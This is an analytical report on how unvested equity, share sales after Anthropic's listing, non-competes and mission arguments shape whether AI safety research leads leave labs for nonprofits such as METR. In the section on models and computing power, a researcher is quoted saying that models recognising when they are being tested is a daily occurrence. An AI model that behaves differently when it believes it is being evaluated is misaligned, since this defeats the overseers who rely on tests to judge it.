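Most awards start with a waiting period, after which the shares for that whole period vest at once and the rest vest in small instalments. For example, a quarter of Krishna Rao's 2024 options at Anthropic vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years, according to Financial Express. By the end of 2025 he had earned 20 months' worth, or about 5.8 million of the 14 million options. He earns about 292,000 more each further month, a gain of $23.8 million at the listing price of $83. A research lead would hold far fewer options, but the schedule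 would work the same way.

Newer staff at Anthropic seem to have a shorter wait. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that employees must stay six months before any equity vests, citing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned.

Restricted stock units (RSUs) tend to vest quarterly. Dario Amodei received 1.7 million in June 2025, with one-twelfth due to vest in February 2026 and the rest in quarterly instalments. Anthropic's RSUs depended on both the company's listing and a period of service, usually four years, so someone who worked past a vesting date before November 2026 still owned no shares. Companies often let people who leave after completing the required service keep such RSUs until a listing, but this depends on the award agreement.

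Labs also grant more equity to people who stay. Rao received his second award in February 2026, when more than half of his 2024 options were still unvested. Each award vests on its own schedule, so an employee who planned to leave once the first had vested will by then be partway through another. Anthropic's new equity plan leaves ample room for further awards, since it allows the company to add shares worth up to 5% of its outstanding stock every year from 2027 to 2036, or about $70 billion a year at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Marcelo Ballve, head of research at Sacra, told Reuters that once Anthropic was public, it would probably reserve equity grants at hiring for top talent. That group is likely to include research leads.

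### Calculating the cost of leaving

The cost of leaving has two parts:

**Cost of leaving = (unvested shares × expected share price) + (future pay at the lab − future pay at the new employer)**

Future pay covers the same period at both employers. It includes any new equity the lab would have granted, but not the existing award, which the first part already counts. For options, the calculation uses the expected gain on each option instead of the share price.

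Suppose a research lead receives $2 million of RSUs that vest evenly over four years. The share price triples, and the lead resigns after 18 months, forfeiting the 62.5% of the award that has not vested. Those shares were worth $1.25 million when the lab granted them and are now worth $3.75 million. By staying, the lead would have received $1.5 million in shares for each of the remaining two and a half years, about three times METR's highest advertised salary.

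The lead also keeps $2.25 million of vested shares, more than the whole award was worth at the start. A rising share price therefore raises the cost of leaving but also makes the lead better able to afford it. The formula includes only the first effect. Someone with a mortgage and little vested equity may be unable to afford a loss that a richer colleague would readily accept.

The cost of leaving normally falls with each vesting date, but a second award can raise it again. The next table continues the example, assuming that the share price stays at triple its original level and that the lab grants another $2 million of RSUs after two years. The second award also vests evenly over four years.

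| Time since joining | Unvested, first award | Unvested, second award | Total forfeited by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $3.75 million | None yet | $3.75 million |
| 2 years, just after the second award | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| 3 years | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| 4 years | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Without the second award, the lead could leave after four years and forfeit nothing. With it, the lead would forfeit $1 million, still far below the peak. To keep that amount at $3 million, a lab would have to make larger or more frequent awards. This is expensive when the first award has tripled in value, because the lab must grant the replacement at the new, higher price.

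The difference in cash pay can be tiny by comparison. OpenAI advertised $555,000 a year plus equity for a "Head of Preparedness" to lead its work on severe AI risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The salary is about $52,000 above the top of METR's advertised range. Over two and a half years, that gap adds up to about $130,000, which would add 3% to the $3.75 million in the example. The gap would be much larger for someone moving to AISI, where the whole pay range is below $176,000.

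### Tax, risk and dismissal

The $3.75 million overstates what the lead would lose, partly because the lead might not have stayed long enough to earn it. Labs can dismiss people, and dismissed employees normally forfeit unvested shares, just as those who resign do. Safety staff have some reason to take the risk of dismissal seriously. In October 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported on the dismissal of people who had been involved in OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Three of them published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissals, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

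Very senior people can negotiate severance protection. Anthropic's three top executives signed agreements in October 2026 that give each of them a further 12 months of vesting on time-based awards if the company dismisses them without cause, according to Financial Express. On Rao's 2024 options alone, the extra vesting would be worth about $286 million at the listing price. Rao was the only one of the three with any severance protection before 2026, so a typical team lead at Anthropic probably has nothing similar.

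Risk also lowers the value of unvested shares. Employees can't sell them to diversify, so a fall in one company's share price could wipe out much of their future wealth. Anthropic also forbids its executives to hedge by taking financial positions that would pay out if its shares fell. A cautious lead might prefer $75 in cash to an expected $100 in unvested shares, although someone sure that the lab will keep growing might not.

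If the lead has a 10% chance each year of losing the job or leaving for some other reason, the expected value of the unvested shares drops from $3.75 million to about $3.3 million. Taking off another quarter for risk leaves about $2.5 million. If tax then takes half, the lead gives up about $1.2 million of spendable money, a third of the original figure. These percentages are illustrative, but none is extreme.

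Tax helps the nonprofit less than this calculation suggests, because the lead would pay tax on a nonprofit salary too. To make up for the loss, the nonprofit would have to pay the full $2.5 million before tax, or almost $1 million a year for two and a half years on top of the salary it already offers.

### Why rival labs find it easier to pay

A rival lab can fully compensate a recruit for forfeited shares by granting new ones. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that in the summer of 2025, Meta offered some senior AI researchers and executives packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and more than 20 OpenAI employees joined it. Most of them presumably had unvested equity at OpenAI, and it did not keep them there. OpenAI responded with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions.

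A nonprofit cannot replace an unvested award the way a competing lab can, so the award may strongly deter a research lead from joining METR even if it does little to stop a move to a competitor. These awards therefore hurt recruiting at nonprofits more than at rival labs, even when labs design them only to keep staff from leaving for each other.

### How much of Anthropic's equity is unvested

Anthropic's options had an intrinsic value of $98.2 billion at 30 June 2026, of which $50.1 billion was vested and exercisable, according to International Business Times UK. The other $48.1 billion still depended on further service. Reuters reported that about $73 billion of a $119 billion total had vested by 30 September. The vested share rose from 51% to 61% in three months, and the unvested amount fell slightly, to about $46 billion.

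Options are therefore becoming somewhat less of a reason for Anthropic's staff, as a group, to stay. Many of the options date from 2024 or earlier, and people who joined that early are also more likely to be experienced. But the totals don't show how much any individual still has to vest. They also include vested options held by people who have left, so the vested share among current staff could be lower than 61%.

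RSUs now account for much of what newer employees stand to lose if they leave. Anthropic had $23.7 billion of unrecognised RSU expense at 30 June, which it expected to record over a weighted average of about 2.1 years, according to NDTV Profit. This expense is not the market value of the unvested RSUs, so it does not measure the total that staff would forfeit by leaving.

The recorded expense for RSUs excludes any rise in the share price since the award. Amodei's 2025 RSUs appear in the accounts at $9.26 million, or about $5.39 each. They were worth $30.3 million by the end of that year and would be worth $142.5 million at the listing price, more than 15 times the recorded amount. For an RSU granted in the summer of 2026 at about $64, the listing price is only 1.3 times the recorded amount, so no single multiplier converts the expense into a market value.

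The $23.7 billion also leaves out the $2.9 billion for work already done by 30 June and the RSUs that Anthropic approved later. Including both brings the accounting cost to about $32 billion. EconoTimes valued all employee equity at $232.5 billion at the listing price. Subtracting the $142 billion gain on options leaves roughly $90 billion for RSUs, nearly three times their accounting cost. This estimate is rough, and some of those RSUs have since vested, but it suggests that the accounting cost greatly understates what staff could forfeit.

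The $2.9 billion expense is about 11% of the combined cost of the RSUs that existed at 30 June, so staff had completed little of the service these awards require. The many employees who had joined within the past year also had more than three years left on a standard four-year award. If they leave for a nonprofit, they will forfeit close to the maximum amount of unvested equity.

### Evidence from other companies

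Economists have tested whether unvested equity keeps people in their jobs. Comparing employees who have a lot of it with employees who have little is a weak test, because companies give the most to people they expect to perform well and fear losing. The better studies use changes in unvested equity that were unrelated to how likely a person was to leave.

*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) examines a change in US accounting rules. From 2005, companies had to record the cost of unvested stock options, and hundreds of them avoided some of that cost by letting existing options vest early. Their chief executives could then leave without forfeiting those options, and their rate of voluntary departure rose from 6% to 19%. Because the companies were responding to an accounting deadline, the rise is good evidence that unvested options had kept some executives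 from leaving.

In *The Option to Quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) studied ordinary employees at companies that had made large option grants to a broad part of the workforce. They tracked turnover using US Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers. Turnover at first fell after a grant. To check that the options were the cause, they looked at unexpected changes in the value of the unvested options. In the third year, however, turnover rose by about as much as it had fallen in total before then, so the options had mostly delayed departures rather than prevented them.

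Both results support the basic mechanism, and there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't apply to AI researchers, but the size of the effect may differ. A chief executive in 2005 differs from a safety research lead in age, wealth and outside opportunities, and has usually not chosen the job out of concern about a catastrophe. The broad-based plans covered people more like a lab's ordinary staff, but their options were worth far less, relative to salary, than awards at Anthropic or OpenAI have been. Larger awards might give people more reason to stay, but they might also make people rich enough, once part of the award has vested, to stop caring about the rest. It is unclear from either study which effect is stronger at a lab.

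Safety researchers may also respond less to money than most employees do. A lead at Anthropic who believes the most useful work is outside the company would weigh that belief against the shares they would forfeit by leaving. But for a researcher who plans to give most of the money away, concern about AI risk can be a reason to stay as well as to leave, since another year's vesting could fund an entire nonprofit team.

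The finding about delay is perhaps the most useful for nonprofits. If it holds for labs, some leaders who decline an offer today would accept it in two years, when more of their shares have vested. A recruiter who keeps in touch and asks about vesting dates could do better than one who treats the first refusal as final. Labs can respond by granting more equity, which the companies the economists studied may not have done on the same scale.

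### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Unvested equity does not keep everyone in place. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks of AI. According to Mills, he had been there four months and forfeited his entire equity award because he left two months before his first vesting date.

Coxon's case shows that some people will leave anyway, but it is weak evidence about research leaders. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he ran a safety team. He also still held equity in OpenAI, which must have made the loss easier to bear. The size of his Anthropic award is not public.

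The timing mattered less than it sounds. Under an even four-year schedule with a six-month wait, two more months would have earned him one-eighth of the award, or $250,000 of a $2 million grant at the grant price. If he had left then, he would still have forfeited the other seven-eighths, which, like any new employee, he could have earned only by staying for years.

Nolan also reported that two Anthropic research leads publicly backed some of Coxon's claims and remained at the company. Evan Hubinger leads its alignment science work, and Samuel Marks leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. They may have stayed because of their shares, or because they thought they could reduce the danger more from inside. Their unvested holdings are not public either, so comparing them with Coxon would not show which reason kept them there.

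Mills contrasts Coxon with earlier researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". If she is right about the vesting, those cases would fit the pattern of delay that Aldatmaz and colleagues found. But public resignations are a poor sample, because researchers who want to leave but stay another year for their stock to vest don't usually announce it.

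### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, leaving OpenAI could put vested equity at risk too. Piper (2024), in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity.

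In the earlier example, the lead forfeits $3.75 million by resigning and keeps $2.25 million. Under OpenAI's terms, a lead who refused to sign could have lost the full $6 million. Signing would have saved the vested $2.25 million but barred the lead from ever criticising OpenAI. That restriction matters especially to safety organisations such as METR, whose staff publish assessments of the labs, because a research lead bound by it could not properly assess OpenAI.

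Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to Roose (2024) in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. His case is better evidence than Coxon's of how much money a person will risk on principle, because he had already earned the equity.

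OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of Piper's report, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", according to CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* (2024). The memo also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

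OpenAI apparently never carried out the threat, but it could still have influenced people deciding whether to sign. It is impossible to know how many kept quiet or stayed in their jobs because of it. Now that OpenAI has withdrawn the threat, staff who leave lose only their unvested equity, as is usual.

OpenAI later also reduced the equity that new hires lose by leaving early. It told staff that it would end the six-month wait before equity starts to vest, NDTV Profit reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Previously, a new research lead with a $2 million award who left after five months would have received none of it. Without the wait, they could keep about $208,000, assuming monthly vesting and an unchanged share price.

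The change gives new hires less reason to stay at OpenAI through their first six months, but this probably won't help nonprofits much, since few people want to move again so soon. It may do more to help OpenAI recruit. A nonprofit leader who is unsure about joining can try the job for a few months and still keep some shares, and would also lose less if dismissed early. After the first six months, the change makes no difference to the unvested balance.

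### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set period. Whether one is enforceable depends mainly on where the person works.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, voids almost all employee non-competes. Since 2024 it has also barred employers from enforcing them even if they were signed in another state. A research lead in San Francisco can therefore resign from a lab on Friday and start at METR in Berkeley on Monday. Confidentiality duties still apply and can limit what a former employee tells an evaluator about the lab's unpublished work.

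In the rest of the United States, state law determines whether noncompete clauses are enforceable, and it varies widely. New York's courts, for example, can enforce a clause they consider reasonable, and the state's governor vetoed a proposed ban in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the Commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

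English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no broader than reasonably necessary. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had clauses that kept some of its staff in Britain from working for competitors for up to a year, in some cases on full pay, according to TechCrunch's *Google is allegedly paying some AI staff to do nothing for a year rather than join rivals* (2025), which cites Business Insider. In 2023 the British government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, and in late 2025 it published further options for reform, including a ban.

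Germany, where several AI companies have offices in Munich, allows non-competes of up to two years, but the employer must pay the person at least half of their former pay during that time. Its Federal Labour Court decided in 2022 that RSUs from a foreign parent company normally don't count when calculating former pay. A research lead who earned most of their income in shares could therefore receive much less than half of their previous income during the non-compete.

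Noncompete clauses may do less to stop moves to nonprofits and government institutes than moves between labs. AISI doesn't sell AI models, and a charity that evaluates them hardly competes with the labs commercially, so a clause limited to competitors might not cover either one. A research lead at Google DeepMind could then have to wait a year to join OpenAI but be free to join AISI at once. A broadly worded clause could still apply, and a cautious candidate would want the lab's written consent or a lawyer's opinion first. That legal advice would cost a nonprofit a tiny fraction of what it would pay to replace unvested shares.

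## What share sales and stock market listings change

Employees can't always sell their vested shares. A private company's stock has no open market, and the company usually has to approve any buyer. A listing creates a market, but a lock-up can bar staff from selling for months. Neither restriction takes the shares away, so a research lead who resigns during a lock-up keeps all vested shares and can sell them once it ends.

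A lock-up can delay a resignation even though it doesn't require anyone to stay employed. A research lead with $5 million of vested shares and little cash may be unable to live on a nonprofit salary until they can sell some of the shares.

Options can make it harder to leave a private company. People who leave a start-up often have only about 90 days to exercise their vested options. They must pay the exercise price, and often tax on the gain, without being able to sell the shares. Anthropic's options had an average exercise price of $2.89 in June 2026, so exercising 100,000 options at that price would cost $289,000 before tax. Once a company has listed and the lock-up allows it, they can sell some of the shares to pay for the rest.

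### Tender offers before the listing

Anthropic's staff had chances to sell shares long before the company listed. In 2025 it offered to buy back shares at the price investors had paid that March, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each. The two-year rule gave newer staff a reason to stay until their second anniversary but no reason to stay longer, since former staff could sell on the same terms.

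Someone who sold $2 million of stock early gave up about 356,000 shares, adjusted for the later split, which were worth $29.6 million at the listing price. But because of the 20% limit, that person still had at least 1.4 million shares.

In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* reported plans for a larger sale. Anthropic completed a tender offer in April for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion, according to International Business Times UK. The sellers included current and former employees. The amount each received is not public, but seven months before the listing, some research leads may already have had enough cash to live on a nonprofit salary.

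### The listing and its limits on sales

Anthropic set its listing price at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. Existing shareholders sold only 23.65 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, according to Mint, so the offering turned very little staff equity into cash. Staff had to sell on the market afterwards. Most companies make staff wait three to six months before selling, but Anthropic let everyone except its founders sell some shares on the first day, according to *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* ("Almost all Anthropic employees are now millionaires"), Antena 3's Romanian account of CNN's reporting.

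| Date | Staff other than founders | Founders |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 10% | None |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results, early 2027 | A further 35% | None |
| Second full trading day after the first-quarter 2027 results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | Probably the remaining 55% | Up to 29% |
| Second full trading day after the third-quarter 2027 results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | No further limit expected | The rest |

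Press accounts describe the release of the 35% differently. International Business Times UK, using the October filing, ties the release to the annual results for 2026. Mint, writing after Anthropic set the price, ties it to the company's "first quarterly" results early in 2027. These are almost certainly the same results. Anthropic had already published its third-quarter figures when it listed, so its next results will cover the fourth quarter and the full year. The results for the first quarter of 2027 will come later in the spring.

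The date for the last 55% is inferred from the release schedule that Financial Express took from the prospectus. Up to 316 million shares became saleable on the first day. If that was 10% of what non-founders held, the last 55% is about 1.7 billion shares. The spring release, of up to 3 billion shares, is the first after the annual results that is large enough to include that many. The schedule predates a late increase in the offering's size, so the final share counts may differ slightly.

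Former employees appear in the same schedule as current ones, so a research lead who resigned the day before the listing could sell 10% on the first day, just like a colleague who stayed. Individual agreements can differ from these general terms.

### Scheduled sales

Once the 10% and 35% releases have passed, most staff will have to sell through a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction, named after a US securities rule, that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Companies normally require these plans only of senior executives and let other staff sell during set periods after each results announcement, according to Mint's July article *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. The plans reduce the risk of insider trading, so executives can speak more openly to staff about the company's finances.

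Anthropic's staff can set up a plan to sell shares only during a five-day window around each quarterly results announcement. US rules then require them to wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees. If a window opens in early May 2027, a lead who sets up a plan then can sell in early July, but one who decides to leave in late May must wait for the August window and cannot sell until October. Anyone counting on share sales to pay for a move to a nonprofit may need to prepare almost five months ahead.

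Mint describes this as a rule for employees, and it is unclear whether it also binds former staff. There is less reason to apply it to them, because their knowledge of the company soon goes out of date. If the rule ends with the job, it gives staff a slight reason to leave. Insider-trading law would still bar anyone who left knowing unpublished results from trading on them.

### Who becomes more likely to leave

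A listing could help nonprofits recruit by making senior lab staff rich enough to accept a nonprofit salary. It could also make recruitment harder if a rising share price increases what those staff would forfeit by leaving.

Dario Amodei seems to have worried that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep employees committed to Anthropic's mission, according to an Axios report cited in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Before the listing, however, Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic, and that employees were put off leaving by how much they would miss out on.

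The two effects apply to different people. Suppose two research leads at Anthropic each hold 100,000 shares. One joined early and has 90,000 vested shares, while the other joined recently and has 10,000. The table values the shares at $83, ignores tax and exercise costs, and assumes the sale limits apply to vested shares.

| | Early joiner | Recent joiner |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps after leaving | $7.47 million | $830,000 |
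| Forfeits by leaving | $830,000 | $7.47 million |
| Can sell on the first day | $747,000 | $83,000 |
| Can also sell after the annual results | $2.61 million | $291,000 |

A research leader who moves from the top of the labs' European salary range to the top of AISI's takes a pay cut of about $247,000 a year. The early joiner's first-day share sale would cover that cut for three years, and the recent joiner's would cover it for four months.

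If the share price doubled, the early joiner would forfeit $1.66 million by leaving but would keep almost $15 million. The recent joiner would forfeit almost $15 million. A higher price therefore makes a move easier for the early joiner to afford and gives the recent joiner much more reason to stay.

The share price has mostly fallen so far. The shares closed 17% above the listing price on the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. That made Anthropic worth about $1.76 trillion, but within nine days its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. At $1 trillion, a share would cost about $55, and the recent joiner would forfeit about $5 million by leaving, down from $8.7 million at the first day's close. A fall of that size lowers this person's cost of leaving more than any of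 the lock-up releases, which don't affect unvested shares.

Hill estimates that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the staff, hold more than $1 million in shares. But most employees had joined within the previous year, so many are in the recent joiner's position. The leaders nonprofits most want are more likely to have joined early, although a leader with large later awards could still have a lot to lose.

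The listing is therefore most likely to free early joiners to leave. However, many of them could already have sold shares in 2025 or April 2026. Someone who stayed at Anthropic after that with several million dollars in cash probably didn't stay because they needed money, so being able to sell more shares may not change their mind.

Anthropic also tries to hire people who care less about money. According to Axios, it asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Candidates can guess which answer the company wants, so the question is a weak filter. If it works at all, share prices should matter less to Anthropic's staff than to most technology workers when they decide whether to stay.

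### Donation matching

Weinberg writes in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that Anthropic's founders have encouraged employees to give some of their shares to charity, and that the company matches the shares employees pledge. This can give a generous employee another reason to stay.

Suppose the recent joiner has pledged a quarter of all their shares to charity and Anthropic matches the pledge one for one. If they left, they would forfeit 22,500 unvested pledged shares, and their charities would lose 22,500 matching shares, worth $1.87 million at the listing price. If they value money for those charities as much as money for themselves, the cost of leaving rises from $7.47 million to about $9.3 million.

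If people who leave keep the match on shares they have already earned, leaving costs the early joiner's charities only about $200,000 in matching shares. If they lose it, leaving costs those charities about $2.1 million, more than twice what the early joiner would personally forfeit. A nonprofit recruiting from Anthropic should ask candidates whether they would keep the match, since people who pledge shares to charity are also likely to be open to nonprofit work.

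The seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. According to the company's filing, these pledges are voluntary and revocable. A founder could also honour one after leaving, so the pledges give founders little reason to stay.

### Studies of departures after listings

Companies tend to list when business is going well, so a simple comparison of departures before and after a listing can mislead. Shai Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, avoided this problem by studying US companies that applied to list between 1985 and 2003. Nearly 1,500 went ahead, and just over 300 withdrew and stayed private. Companies were more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index fell in the two months after they applied. Those falls had little to do with any one company's research, so Bernstein could use them to separate the effect of listing from the effect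 of already doing well.

He then followed the companies' patents for five years, measuring their quality by how often later patents cited them. The quality of new patents fell by roughly 40% at the companies that listed, relative to the companies that stayed private. Skilled inventors became more likely to leave, and those who remained produced less influential work. The listed companies also attracted new inventors, replacing some of the talent they lost.

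This supports the prediction that listings lead some senior researchers to leave, but it doesn't show that wealth was the reason. Inventors might also have left because a listed company wanted less risky, more commercial research. Bernstein could see a move only when the inventor patented something for a new employer, so his data would probably miss someone who left to run a safety nonprofit.

*Going Entrepreneurial?* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2017) uses US Census records that link workers to employers to track where people went, and also compares completed listings with withdrawn ones. After a listing, more employees left for start-ups, but the number leaving for established companies did not change. Babina and colleagues present evidence that new wealth made employees more willing to take the risk of moving to a start-up.

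This is the more encouraging result for nonprofits, because a young safety nonprofit resembles a start-up in some ways, with a small staff and uncertain funding. But a start-up also offers its own shares and the hope of a second fortune. Some of the people a listing frees to leave Anthropic will want to found AI companies, and nonprofits will have to compete with those companies too.

### Departures from Anthropic since the listing

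On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures. There is no good public evidence of them so far. Nine days later, Nolan reported, citing three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. That might eventually lead people to leave, but it doesn't show how many have left. Jacob Coxon, who spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed, had resigned two months earlier.

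A few weeks can show very little about such a small group. Suppose Anthropic has 50 safety research leaders and 10% of them leave in a normal year. The chance that none leaves in any given four weeks is about 68%. If the listing tripled the rate to 30% a year, the chance would still be about 32%. So a first month without departures is quite likely even if the listing has had a large effect.

Staff have also had little time to act. Most could sell only 10% of their shares at first, and someone planning to leave might reasonably wait for the 35% release in early 2027 or the larger one in the spring. A count of senior departures through the end of 2027 would be much more informative, especially if compared with the same count for OpenAI, which had not listed when Anthropic did.

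## Reasons other than pay for joining or leaving a lab

Selling shares can make leaving a lab affordable, but a research lead still needs a reason to go. Labs offer access to unreleased models and computing power, along with experienced colleagues and some influence over what the company releases. Nonprofits and government institutes offer more freedom to publish and more independence from commercial goals.

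### Models, computing power and colleagues

Most outside researchers study models that the public can use. They can test how these models behave, and if a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), they can also examine its internal workings. A research lead inside a lab can also study unreleased models and copies saved during training. Jacob Coxon told Mills that models recognising when someone is testing them is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A team needs the lab's saved copies to find out when in training a frontier model starts to do this.

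A lab has far more computing power than any safety nonprofit, so a research lead there can run larger experiments, but only with the share that the lab allots. Rishub Jain joined Google DeepMind's safety team in 2023 and studied how people and AI systems could oversee models together. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues found that the combination identified vulnerabilities only modestly better than AI alone. According to NDTV Profit, Jain wanted to continue but his colleagues didn't, so he left the team, worked on the idea in his spare time and paid for some of the computing himself.

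In 2026 Jain co-founded a nonprofit, Sampura Research, which has raised $6.5 million and has pledges for another $4.2 million. He says he will have more resources for his work there, even though Google spends billions on AI. A research leader whose agenda the lab supports would probably have more resources at the lab.

Experienced colleagues can spot a flawed experiment early and take over part of an agenda without much supervision. Each safety researcher who joins Anthropic gives others another reason to join, so a nonprofit recruiting a research lead must also compete with the team that person would work with at the lab.

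### The case for working inside a lab

Joe Carlsmith led a research team at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he writes that the job might be "the best way I can help the transition to advanced AI go well".

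Carlsmith argues that labs are unusually well placed to run safety research on the most capable models and publish the results, set an example for the rest of the industry, and provide credible evidence that their own technology is dangerous. He had also spent years writing about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. At Anthropic he hoped to learn what his proposals were missing and to work with the people most likely to carry them out.

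Carlsmith gives the technology the labs are building a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and he thinks a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge. But other companies may build it anyway, so he prefers the present situation to one in which Anthropic doesn't exist. He also argues that even if he is wrong about Anthropic, a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall.

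Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic despite similar fears. According to Nolan, Hubinger has written that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes the dilemma of safety staff he knows at the labs. If they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

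The case for staying depends on whether a lab will follow its safety staff's advice when doing so is expensive. Carlsmith himself is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic giving up a lot of commercial success.

### How much influence safety staff have

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team. In his resignation letter, which he republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he lists among his successes developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and putting them into production. Someone outside the company could have designed similar defences, but putting them into production required working there. Sharma also wrote one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

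Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had much less success when he tried to stop Google from licensing its AI to the Pentagon without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he got about 250 colleagues to sign a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body, and consulted experts in military and surveillance law.

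Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner spoke to some of the people who reported to them but never received an assessment. In April 2026, Google signed a deal that he says contained no binding restrictions on either use. He resigned because he felt he could not stay in good conscience. He concludes that having "a seat at the table" does not work, because safety-minded staff won nothing binding on what may have been the clearest ethical question the company will ever face.

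This is strong evidence about military sales at Google but weaker evidence about safety work in general. Turner had no formal authority over the contract, whereas Sharma worked on safeguards as part of his job. Turner also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and that Anthropic kept its own restrictions despite threats from the Pentagon. A research leader considering a job at a lab should therefore ask which decisions the job covers and what the company has done when safety conflicted with its other interests.

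### The case for working outside a lab

Freedom to publish is partly negotiable. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there. He can write about AI in general if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself, and he says that if this arrangement failed, he would treat it as a strong reason to leave. A less established researcher might not get such terms. Sharma wrote two internal documents, on planning for high-risk situations and on transparency and accountability, that he would like to share but cannot because of confidentiality agreements. A research lead who cannot share work also has less to show funders and future recruits.

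Independence from commercial goals also attracts people outside safety research. Dean, who left Google in August 2026, told the New York Times that he could now make decisions that didn't purely serve a company's financial interests, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In safety research, this freedom lets a research lead pursue a question whose answer might delay a product.

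Joe Benton makes a stronger argument for independence. He says he left Anthropic's safety team for METR because the public can't see what frontier labs are doing. Competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, he argues, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. The labs could agree to joint restraint, but this would require political will and protection from antitrust law. He doubts that political will can develop "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out.

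Benton wants to show that independent checks are possible, so that companies have more reason to deal with the risks. He also wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report serious incidents and near-misses, and submit their safety frameworks to outside assessment. An employee can help produce this information, but outsiders have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself, even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

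Carlsmith and Benton both support slowing AI development, so they disagree less than their choices of employer suggest. Carlsmith thinks a leading lab's warnings can be unusually credible. However, one reader who replied to his essay said that many people dismiss the labs' talk of extinction as marketing. If that reaction is common, it supports Benton's view.

Benton's argument has two weak points. METR relies on the companies it evaluates to give it access to their models, and the public might learn about a danger and still do nothing. Benton also presumably learned at Anthropic what an evaluator should look for, so the case for leaving may be strongest for people who have already worked at a lab for some years.

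### Resignations that do not lead to a nonprofit

Of the four people whose resignations this section describes in detail (Benton, Coxon, Sharma and Turner), only Benton gives a reason that directly favors taking a job at a safety nonprofit.

Coxon said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Staff at every lab can make the same argument, which can keep them all racing even if none of them wants to.

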